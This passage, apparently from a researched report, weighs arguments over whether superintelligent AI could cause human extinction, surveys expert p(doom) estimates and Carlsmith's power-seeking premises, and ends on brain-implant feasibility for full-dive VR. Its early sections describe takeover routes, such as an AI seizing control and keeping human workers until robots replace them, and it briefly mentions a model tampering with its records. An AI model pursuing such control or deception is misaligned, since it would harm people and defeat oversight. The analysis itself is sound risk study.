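But an incomplete list doesn't show that one of the missing methods would work. You can be sure of losing to a good chess program without predicting its moves, because the rules give it a way to win. If it had only its king left, it couldn't checkmate you however well it played. A superintelligence might likewise find no practical way to kill everyone, or find that every way needed equipment it couldn't get. Information Age makes the second point with the paperclip example, arguing that turning the planet into factories would require planning permission and that the builders would face lawsuits and protesters.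 Those obstacles might delay a superintelligence, but they would protect people only while courts and governments could still enforce their decisions.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. She told Scripps News that claims you can't prove or disprove resemble religious arguments. El Louadi (2025) similarly calls the extinction thesis a speculative hypothesis, not a demonstrated probability. The Observatory concedes part of this, saying that calculations would do little to prove or disprove its scenario and that much depends on whether you find the story plausible.

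Khlaaf's objection is a serious problem for Soares, because he says extinction is the most likely outcome. It is weaker against someone who says only that unknown methods might exist. A sceptic who is certain they don't exist is also making an untestable claim. Some parts of the argument can be tested safely. Researchers could check whether AI systems invent useful technologies that specialists hadn't foreseen, or can run a factory for a month without help. Repeated failures would weaken the unknown-means argument but wouldn't refute it.

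### Would an AI have to kill everyone at once?

The Observatory's other argument doesn't need an unknown method. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a territory, because they only need to break its resistance. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, to surrender:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.01%

An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could then take as long as it needed, so it would not have to kill everyone in a single attack.

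The Dutch case supports some of this argument. During the occupation, the Germans murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews. They could do this because they controlled the police, the records and the railways. Other countries' armies ended the occupation after five years, but no outside army could rescue humanity as a whole. The bombing also came during a ground invasion, so the 0.01% figure leaves out most of the force Germany needed, and an AI would have to find some substitute for Germany's army.

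An AI that took control first could also put off meeting one of RAND's four requirements, the ability to keep running without people. Killing people quickly would leave it without the workers who keep its power on, but an AI in control could make them keep working until it had machines to replace them. It would still need a reason to kill people who no longer threatened it, and being in control wouldn't give it one.

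### Could people lose their habitat?

Humans have driven many species to extinction without wanting to. Farmers who drain a marsh usually want the land and may not know which frogs live there. In the same way, AI systems could take more of the planet's land, energy and raw materials until too little remained for people. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, David Krueger expects that extinction could happen gradually like this, through the kind of disempowerment he described with Kulveit, or through a sudden attack.

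Growth of this kind can look harmless for a long time. Suppose, as an invented example, that data centres, robot factories and their power supplies occupy 0.01% of the world's land, and that this area doubles every five years. They would cover about 10% of the land after 50 years and all of it less than 17 years later. People would surely notice well before then, and many already oppose new data centres. Whether they could still stop the expansion would depend on how much authority and income they had kept.

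Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, estimated the share of species that die out when a newly capable species or genus appears, using cases such as the large animals that disappeared soon after humans arrived. The estimates ranged from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.69%, so on that record most species survive the arrival of a more capable one.

The average may understate the danger. Humans have had to leave much of the living world in place because they need food and air. Machines need neither, and might run better on a colder or drier planet. But humans are far more adaptable than most animals, and can understand what is happening to them and fight back.

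Losing most of the land would not be enough to cause extinction either, because a few thousand people could live on a small island that the machines had no use for. To kill everyone, the machines would have to change something that people need everywhere, such as the temperature or the composition of the air. Vermeer says that none of his scenarios could come about by accident, and he is probably right about those, since killing the people in the last isolated villages would take a deliberate search. But a change to the whole atmosphere would reach those villages even if it was made for some other purpose.

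### Do the machines need people?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and other AI researchers at Google and Canadian universities, argues that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but extremely unlikely. It rejects the idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, including many animals more intelligent than plants.

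The example is a good answer to anyone who treats intelligence as the whole explanation. It also supports the other side, because the plants had no goals and still did enormous damage by changing the environment that other species depended on.

Richards and colleagues say that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting, or by altering the climate or habitat. They argue that AI can't yet do any of these by itself. It doesn't hunt, and people decide how much energy it uses and how many data centres to build. It doesn't compete with people for resources either, because people supply everything it runs on. They mine the metals, build the chip factories, lay the cables and repair the power stations.

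A superintelligence would presumably know that it needs us as much as we need oxygen-producing plants, so Richards and colleagues expect it to protect us. RAND's researchers similarly wrote that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

This is probably the best reason to think that today's AI systems couldn't bring about extinction and carry on afterwards. It is less reassuring about outcomes short of extinction. People need plants but have still cleared huge areas of forest and driven individual plant species extinct. If machines needed ten million technicians and miners, an AI would have a reason to keep those workers and their families alive, but that need would do very little to protect the other eight billion people. The argument also assumes that the AI plans ahead. A badly designed system might destroy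 something it needed, and a human attacker using AI might not care whether the machines kept running.

### How long would the dependence last?

Richards and colleagues expect machines to depend on people for a long time. To end that dependence, somebody would have to automate the whole chain from mining to chipmaking, including the transport in between. They point out that robotics had been advancing much more slowly than software, which people can copy almost instantly. People could also intervene at each major step.

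Their description of robotics is three years old. AI has improved a great deal since then, but progress in software work is weak evidence of whether a machine can repair a pump in a flooded mine. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks that the capable robots RAND had in mind may come soon, and that even without them an AI could hire people or trick them into helping. Hiring people might help an AI start an attack, but it would need another way to keep the power stations running once those people were dead.

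Adapting Salotti's test for a Mars settlement, one could say that machines would stop depending on people once they could do more work than their own upkeep required. Suppose a million robots can do a million robot-years of work in a year. If repairing and replacing them, and supplying their chips and electricity, takes 1.2 million robot-years, they will gradually break down. If it takes 0.8 million, they can maintain themselves and use the remaining fifth of their work to build more robots.

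They wouldn't have to automate today's whole economy to reach that point. Most of it serves people, and robots don't need restaurants, schools or hospitals. They might also have some time to automate the parts they do need. Salotti assumes that vehicles, computers and robots last about ten years, so a stock of spare equipment could keep some machines going while they learned to make replacements. But a stockpile wouldn't help for long without electricity, and advanced chips come from factories that rely on thousands of specialised suppliers.

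Businesses have their own reasons to reduce AI's dependence on people. A mining company that buys robots wants to save on wages and avoid accidents, and a chipmaker that automates a factory wants fewer defects. Neither needs to consider whether machines could survive without humanity. The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe would therefore look like ordinary investment decisions. Somebody would have to turn down a profitable investment because of what all these investments together might make possible.

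## How likely do experts think extinction is, and what are the numbers worth?

RAND's researchers asked whether AI could kill everyone, but they didn't estimate the probability. Many other people have given a probability that AI leads to catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)". Published estimates run from below 0.01% to 99.99%, partly because people are answering different questions.

### Who gave which number

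The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace has led four polls of researchers who publish in the main AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third, from 2023, with 2,778 respondents. For the main question about risk, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline.

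The researchers answered the fourth poll in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The median answer had doubled since 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. About half of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more.

In 2022, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, argued over their forecasts for months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer panel. In May and June 2026, its members estimated the chance of a disaster smaller than extinction, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

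Other figures come from people who work on the problem. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled attendees, and 59 let them publish their answers. Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of the big AI laboratories. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* highlights Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high.

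| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (1,321 got this question) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | December 2024 | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 89 superforecasters | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
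| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | The same | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
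| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Quoted in September 2026 | "Doom" | None given | 99.99% |

The means are higher than the medians because a few very high answers raise the mean. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%.

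### How much comes from the question?

Estimates can differ several-fold depending on which outcome is being estimated. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, four times their estimate for extinction. Neither number includes a future in which people survive but have no power over what happens.

Paul Christiano's estimates also vary with the outcome in question. In a single 2023 post, he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 20% chance that most people would die within those ten years. None of these is a probability of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 46% in a passage that begins with the risk of extinction, though it warns that definitions of doom vary.

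People often mention only extinction when they repeat an estimate that also covers a less dramatic outcome. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes AI Impacts' latest median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The question researchers answered also covered disempowerment, so their figure for extinction alone could be much lower. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, guesses that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. At that rate, a 10% chance of takeover would mean a 2.5% chance of extinction.

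Deadlines matter too. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's deadline correctly as "within the next decade", but its summary says "this decade", which ends about six years earlier. To see how much a deadline can change, suppose that the risk is the same every year and comes to 10% over ten years. By 2100, 74 years away, it would be:

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%

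Hubinger probably doesn't expect the risk to be constant, since he fears one particular development, but his 10% is still far more alarming than a forecast of 10% by 2100.

Estimates also depend on what people assume about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were five times as worried about a world where AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030 as about one where it remains a capable assistant. Two questions that seem to mean the same thing can also get different answers. In AI Impacts' latest poll, researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098.

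### How much comes from the people?

Differences in the questions asked can't fully explain why estimates vary. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters forecast the same event with the same deadline, and the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of argument, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, hardly narrowed the gap.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet also gave all respondents the same definition and deadline, 2050, when it surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and other experts. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60–80%. Others called it low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a figure.

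The estimates also depend on who chooses to answer. People who attend a summit on existential risk usually already consider the subject serious, so their median of 25% is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk averaged about 50% on almost the same question that AI Impacts asked. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative.

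AI Impacts invited nearly everyone who had published in six leading venues, but only about 10% replied to the latest poll. If a third of all those researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, and they were twice as likely as the rest to reply, half of the respondents would say 10% or more, which is roughly what the poll found. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. In the 2023 round, her team offered payment and revealed little about the content before people agreed to take part, which should have reduced this kind of response bias. The poll also probably included too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less.

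A smaller poll by Cybernews in October 2026 got a similar result. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the 103 AI researchers polled saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe this century.

### What the public thinks

Pollsters seldom ask the public for a percentage. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). We can't tell from these answers what probability each person had in mind, since somebody who answers "somewhat likely" might mean 10% or 60%.

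Americans seem to want AI development slowed rather than stopped, according to a September 2026 poll covered in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* In Russia, 59% of 1,800 adults surveyed in November said fears of losing control of AI were justified, Komsomolskaya Pravda reported. The figure was 68% among people over 60 and 49% among those under 30. The question was about control, so it doesn't measure how many Russians expect extinction.

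### Carlsmith's six premises

Most people who give a p(doom) figure don't show how they reached it. The best-known exception is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He broke the argument that misaligned AI would seek power into six premises about what would happen by 2070, and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

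| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
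| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives the chance that all six are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are for an existential catastrophe in which humanity loses power, and some or all people might survive it.

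The total is very sensitive to the inputs. If you were 90% sure of every premise, you would get:

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

So someone who finds every step of the argument very convincing should still give the conclusion only slightly better than even odds. At 99% for each premise, the combined probability is 94%, and at 50% it is under 2%. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises reached combined figures from far below 1% to over 75%. His method let them see which premises they disagreed about.

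### Does splitting the argument make the risk look small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of estimate the "multiple-stage fallacy". If you list enough steps and give each a moderate probability, you can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six obstacles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each one, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

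The multiplication was correct. One likely mistake is forgetting that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened. A candidate who has survived four obstacles is probably stronger than you thought, so his chance at the fifth should go up. People also tend to avoid saying 98% even when they should, and multiplying six answers that are too low can make the total much too low. A list of steps can also leave out other ways of reaching the same result. Carlsmith's total, for example, excludes catastrophes in which people deliberately use AI to do harm.

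Defenders of the method reply that the probability of six things all happening is the product of the six conditional probabilities. Splitting a claim into steps doesn't lower the correct answer, and it can make the weakest step in a persuasive story easier to notice. Carlsmith stated his premises conditionally, so to estimate the fifth, for instance, you have to assume that AI has already done $1 trillion of damage. That damage would make the systems seem more dangerous, but it would also warn people, so assuming it could raise or lower the probability of the fifth premise.

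You can also make disaster look likely by splitting up the good outcome. Suppose that humanity survives only if six things go right, each with a 90% chance. The chance of survival is then 53% and the chance of disaster 47%. Estimating the risk both ways is a useful check. If the answers are far apart, some of the inputs must be wrong.

### Can anyone know these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should disregard all these figures. In September 2026 they reposted their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, on their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. In a new preface, they write that the main effect of p(doom) is to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. They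 object specifically to forecasts of this risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction by AI has no reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to estimate its probability from. A car insurer, by contrast, can estimate your chance of crashing from the records of thousands of similar drivers. Freitas-Groff tried to find a reference class in species that met a more capable rival, but the figures varied enormously, and people are unlike any of those species. There is also no theory of how superintelligent systems behave comparable to the physics astronomers use, along with data on orbits, to estimate the chance of a rare asteroid strike.

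That leaves personal judgement, which you would normally trust if the forecaster had a good record. But a good record on elections may not carry over to AI, and it takes a very long time to identify a bad forecaster of rare events. Even if someone correctly gives ten unrelated disasters a 10% chance each, there is a 35% chance that none of them happens, so ten false alarms would be weak evidence against the forecaster. Extinction forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to see that the sceptics were wrong.

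Forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction, but it doesn't show that the true risk is high, because an AI could excel at mathematics without having the wish or ability to kill anyone.

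Michael Vermeer of RAND calls such predictions "prophecies" that rest on assumptions nobody can test, according to Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Expertise in AI may not help much with predicting the later steps of an extinction scenario. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* says most AI insiders know very little about the fields, such as biology, from which they expect the fatal threat to come. Even Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the probability, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports, and he told CNN that anyone who gives one is making a wild guess, according to Axios.

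The guesses can also be unstable. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* gives an estimate about five times the 3.38% its writer had reached about a year earlier. Such a large change is reasonable if the evidence changed that much, but it makes the decimal places hard to trust.

### Why people estimate anyway

The usual answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to decide what to do about the risk of extinction. A government that does nothing is acting as though the risk is too small to justify the cost of reducing it. It has still made an estimate, but nobody can criticise it because it isn't written down. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, takes this view. Nobody knows whether AI will kill us all, but the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys are the best attempt available.

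How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on its use. A safety measure that cost $100 billion and removed a tenth of the risk to eight billion people would save eight million lives on average if the risk were 1%, at $12,500 each. If the risk were 0.01%, it would save 80,000, at $1.25 million each. American regulators regularly approve rules that cost more than that per life saved, so the measure would be worth buying in both cases, and the disagreement over p(doom) would hardly matter to the decision.

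But a measure that cost $20 trillion for the same benefit would cost $2.5 million per life saved if the risk were 1%, and $250 million if it were 0.01%. To decide whether it was worth the money, you would need to know which risk estimate was closer to the truth, and nobody does. All of this also assumes that the measure would remove a tenth of the risk, which is another guess.

This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position on policy. They argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a burdensome restriction needs reasons that officials can explain to the public. In a May 2026 essay, they say the case must be especially strong when a measure responds to harms that haven't happened, falls on companies rather than on whoever misuses their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

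They accept that evidence of an existential risk might come too late to act on, which weakens their position. A government that waits for a validated model of extinction may never get one, whether or not the danger is real. Rough estimates can still help it choose between cheap precautions, but these estimates vary too widely to support much more than that.

### Is the talk of extinction marketing?

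The charge of fear marketing rests partly on the timing of the companies' share sales, which Benthall (2026) also notes in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. A product that could end the world sounds extremely powerful, and investors might pay more for it. TVW describes critics who fear that frightening warnings will also lead to rules that favour tech giants over smaller competitors. Yann LeCun tells the programme that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger".

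The opposite argument is that the warnings are bad for business. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians used them to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations. It also notes that individuals who speak out can gain from podcasts, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. These rewards give them a motive to exaggerate that is separate from selling AI.

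Private conversations are better evidence, because they don't advertise anything to the public. Coxon wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press, and that he heard the same people express fear privately. If the fear were only a sales pitch, you would expect them to sound afraid in public and calm in private. We have only Coxon's word for what he heard. But the argument about superintelligence is also much older than these companies, and many people who make it have never worked for one. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of Palisade's interviewees, sensibly encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

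In a leaked copy of its share prospectus, Anthropic warned that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times. Companies can face lawsuits if they hide risks from investors, so their lawyers tend to list even remote ones. The warning is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and it doesn't prove that Anthropic expects a catastrophe or that it is showing off.

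### Is it a distraction from present harms?

Gary Marcus, who thinks Coxon exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that constant attention to the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* lists discrimination, privacy and labour rights among the neglected problems, and criticises AI Impacts for how it framed its question about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the culture around p(doom) damages broader work on safety.

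Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who saw news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern.

AI researchers also seem able to worry about both. In AI Impacts' latest poll, 83% said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is consistent with the median of 10%, since someone can give a disaster a one in ten chance and still worry more about something likelier.

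However, Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals worry about, and institutions face stricter limits on time and money. A legislature may have time for only one AI bill in a session, and a foundation that gives a million dollars to research on superintelligence can't give the same million to research on discrimination. The two causes compete less when one policy serves both. Independent inspectors at AI companies, for example, could find a biased hiring system as well as a model that tampers with its records.

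## Can full-dive virtual reality and mind uploading be built?

Nobody can build full-dive virtual reality or upload a human mind today. Neither would break a known law of physics, so the feasibility argument depends on how far researchers have got with each component and how quickly they could develop the rest.

Full dive would require feeding all your senses through the nervous system, reading the movements you intend, blocking your real movements, and keeping your body healthy while you lie still. Most recent advances in brain-computer interfaces are in reading signals from the brain. Writing signals into it is a different and mostly harder job, but news reports tend to treat any advance in these interfaces as a step towards everything full dive requires.

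### Reading intended movement

When you decide to move your hand, neurons in your motor cortex fire in a characteristic pattern. Many paralysed people still produce these patterns, although the signals never reach their muscles. An implant records the voltage at each electrode, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movements.

Neuralink's N1 appears to be the largest implant that people live with. It has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads thinner than a hair, according to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026). More than 30 people had taken part in the company's trials by 25 November 2026. That day, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a "pivotal" trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device, as Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain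 implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports.

Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's own figures, which show several participants controlling a cursor about as fast as an able-bodied person with a mouse. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers. Expansión describes a man with a spinal cord injury who used his implant to drive cars and fly aircraft in *Grand Theft Auto VI*. But a cursor needs only a direction, a speed and a click, while a system that let someone run across a virtual field would have to follow dozens of joints at once.

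An implant can also do less than its number of electrodes suggests. Some of the threads in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, pulled back within weeks of surgery, and engineers had to change the software to compensate. According to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, 39% of the electrodes worked in the next patient, which is about 400. Neuralink says the signal was better in 18 of the 20 participants after Arbaugh.

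Other groups lay electrodes on the brain's surface instead of pushing them into it. In April 2024 surgeons at Mount Sinai in New York temporarily placed 4,096 electrodes on one patient's brain, using four thin films made by Precision Neuroscience, according to Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience deploys 4,096 electrodes in brain-computer interface procedure*. Mount Sinai calls this a record for a human brain and says the work has begun to map sensation down to individual fingers.

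Researchers have tested a much denser device in animals. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (2025) describes a flexible chip 50 micrometres thick. Each channel carries a separate stream of data, so the chip can record from only a small fraction of its electrodes at once. The device worked for up to two weeks in pigs and up to two months in monkeys.

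Nobody has enough long-term evidence to say how safe implanted brain-computer interfaces are over decades. The review *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) found that studies were small, sometimes counted the same patients as other studies, and often had incomplete follow-up. Paradromics, whose implant aims to restore speech, says it plans to follow its first long-term participant for six years.

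### Writing sights into the brain

An electrode writes to the brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. In the visual cortex, this usually produces a phosphene, a spot or flash of light that isn't there.

*Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. Surgeons implanted 96 electrodes in her visual cortex, and 88 of them produced phosphenes (perceived spots of light). With training she learned to recognise some letters, including I, L and O. The surgeons removed the implant after six months without complications.

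Later patients have received more electrodes. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* reports on one blind man with 400 and another with 512. Researchers have studied the first man for three years and are still mapping the second man's phosphenes, the spots of light he sees when the electrodes stimulate his brain. If each of the 512 electrodes produced one clean dot, he would see a picture about 23 dots wide and 22 high, while an ordinary virtual-reality headset shows each eye millions of pixels.

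Phosphenes don't combine as neatly as pixels either. *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology* reports that people with retinal implants described seeing "flickering lights" or the lights of the Eiffel Tower, and had to learn what different flashes meant. *Advances in neuroprostheses* says that producing phosphenes is still far from reproducing natural vision. It cites an experiment in which monkeys with 1,024-channel implants in the visual cortex identified a direction of movement only 70–80% of the time.

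The best clinical results come from PRIMA, a chip implanted under the retina rather than in the brain, which helps people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Patients in a 38-person trial could read an average of 25.5 more letters on an eye chart, about five lines, according to Retinal Physician's *PRIMA launches in Europe following CE mark*. The chip can do this with only 378 electrodes because it stimulates surviving cells in the retina, which pass the signal to the brain in the usual way, according to BrightFocus' *PRIMA implant brings vision restoration within reach*.

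Neuralink plans to bypass the eye with an implant called Blindsight. Elon Musk said on 3 December 2026 that the first one would be ready "soon", but nobody had yet tested it in a person, according to Realitatea's *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026). In March 2025 he had promised a first human implant by the end of that year. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* also reports that in July 2024 he forecast a thousand Neuralink patients by 2026.

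A sighted person might not need any of this, because a screen already sends a detailed picture to the brain through the eyes. Headphones do the same for sound through the ears. A hybrid system could use both, with implants only for the senses a headset can't reach. This would be less ambitious than full dive but would avoid the hardest part of writing signals into the brain.

### The other senses

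Hearing is the sense that implants can reproduce best. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve through about 12 to 22 electrodes. Many users can hold a conversation in a quiet room, but music often sounds poor. Like PRIMA, the cochlear implant works well with few electrodes partly because it stimulates a pathway that already carries the right kind of information to the brain.

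Researchers can also produce simple sensations of touch. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher, Robert Gaunt and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh described a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm with his thoughts. When they sent signals from the robot's fingers to electrodes in his sensory cortex, he felt the contact in his own hand and completed tasks in about half the time. These sensations helped him tell when he was holding an object, but they are far simpler than the feeling of rain over the whole skin.

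Taste and smell have received much less attention. A current on the tongue can produce a sour or metallic taste. In a small study in 2019, surgeons stimulated electrodes high in the noses of five volunteers, and three reported smells, including some like onion or fruit. The nose has about 400 kinds of smell receptor, and simulating the smell of a bakery convincingly would require the right mixture of signals from them. Nobody knows how to produce a chosen smell reliably with electricity.

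Balance depends on organs in the inner ear that detect rotation and acceleration. Doctors at Johns Hopkins have implanted electrodes next to the nerves from these organs in a small number of patients, some of whom walked more steadily as a result. *Novel neurodigital interface reduces motion sickness in virtual reality* (2024) reports a marked reduction in nausea among people using headsets. Reducing the conflict between the eyes and inner ears is easier than producing a convincing sensation of doing a somersault.

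### Keeping the body still and healthy

Neuralink's participants are already paralysed, so they don't risk acting out their movements in the room. A healthy full-dive user would need temporary paralysis that could be reversed immediately.

The brain temporarily paralyses most of the body during dreams. In rapid-eye-movement sleep, circuits in the brainstem block most signals to the muscles but spare breathing and eye movements. For full-dive virtual reality, engineers would have to trigger similar paralysis in someone who was awake, keep it going for hours and end it at once if there was a fire. The drugs that anaesthetists use to paralyse patients would be unsuitable because they also stop breathing.

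For a session of two or three hours, the body would need little more care than it does at night. Caring for the body of someone who lived in the virtual world would be much harder. Volunteers in bed-rest experiments lose muscle and bone within weeks, and people who can't move get pressure sores unless somebody turns them. Electrical stimulation could exercise some muscles, but users would also need food, washing and medical care. Hospitals can provide all of this for one patient, but providing it for most of humanity would take an enormous workforce or very good robots.

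### How long would it take to reach a million channels?

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once with electrodes had doubled about every 7.4 years. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) reports that the trend had held up a decade later. Suppose human implants follow it, and take a million channels as the target, roughly the number of nerve fibres that leave one eye. Starting with Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes, and generously treating each as a working channel, the time needed is:

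7.4 × log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 1,024) ≈ 7.4 × 9.9 ≈ 73 years

That gives a date around 2100. Stevenson later revised the doubling time to six years, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which itself estimates 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging. The answer changes a lot with the trend and the starting point:

| Doubling time | Years from 1,024 channels | Years from 4,096 channels |
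|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years (electrodes, 2011 estimate) | 73 | 59 |
| 6 years (electrodes, Stevenson's update) | 60 | 48 |
| 5.2 years (electrodes, 2024 estimate) | 52 | 41 |
| 1.6 years (imaging) | 16 | 13 |

The imaging in the last row usually involves adding a protein that makes neurons glow, then watching them through a microscope. Researchers have recorded about a million neurons this way in mice. Doing it in people would probably require altering their neurons and fitting optics inside the skull. The method is also slow, so it often misses individual signals.

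The electrode rows may also be misleading. They are based on counts of recorded neurons, mostly in laboratory animals, but an electrode in a person may detect several neurons or none. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) warns that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as recording methods have diversified.

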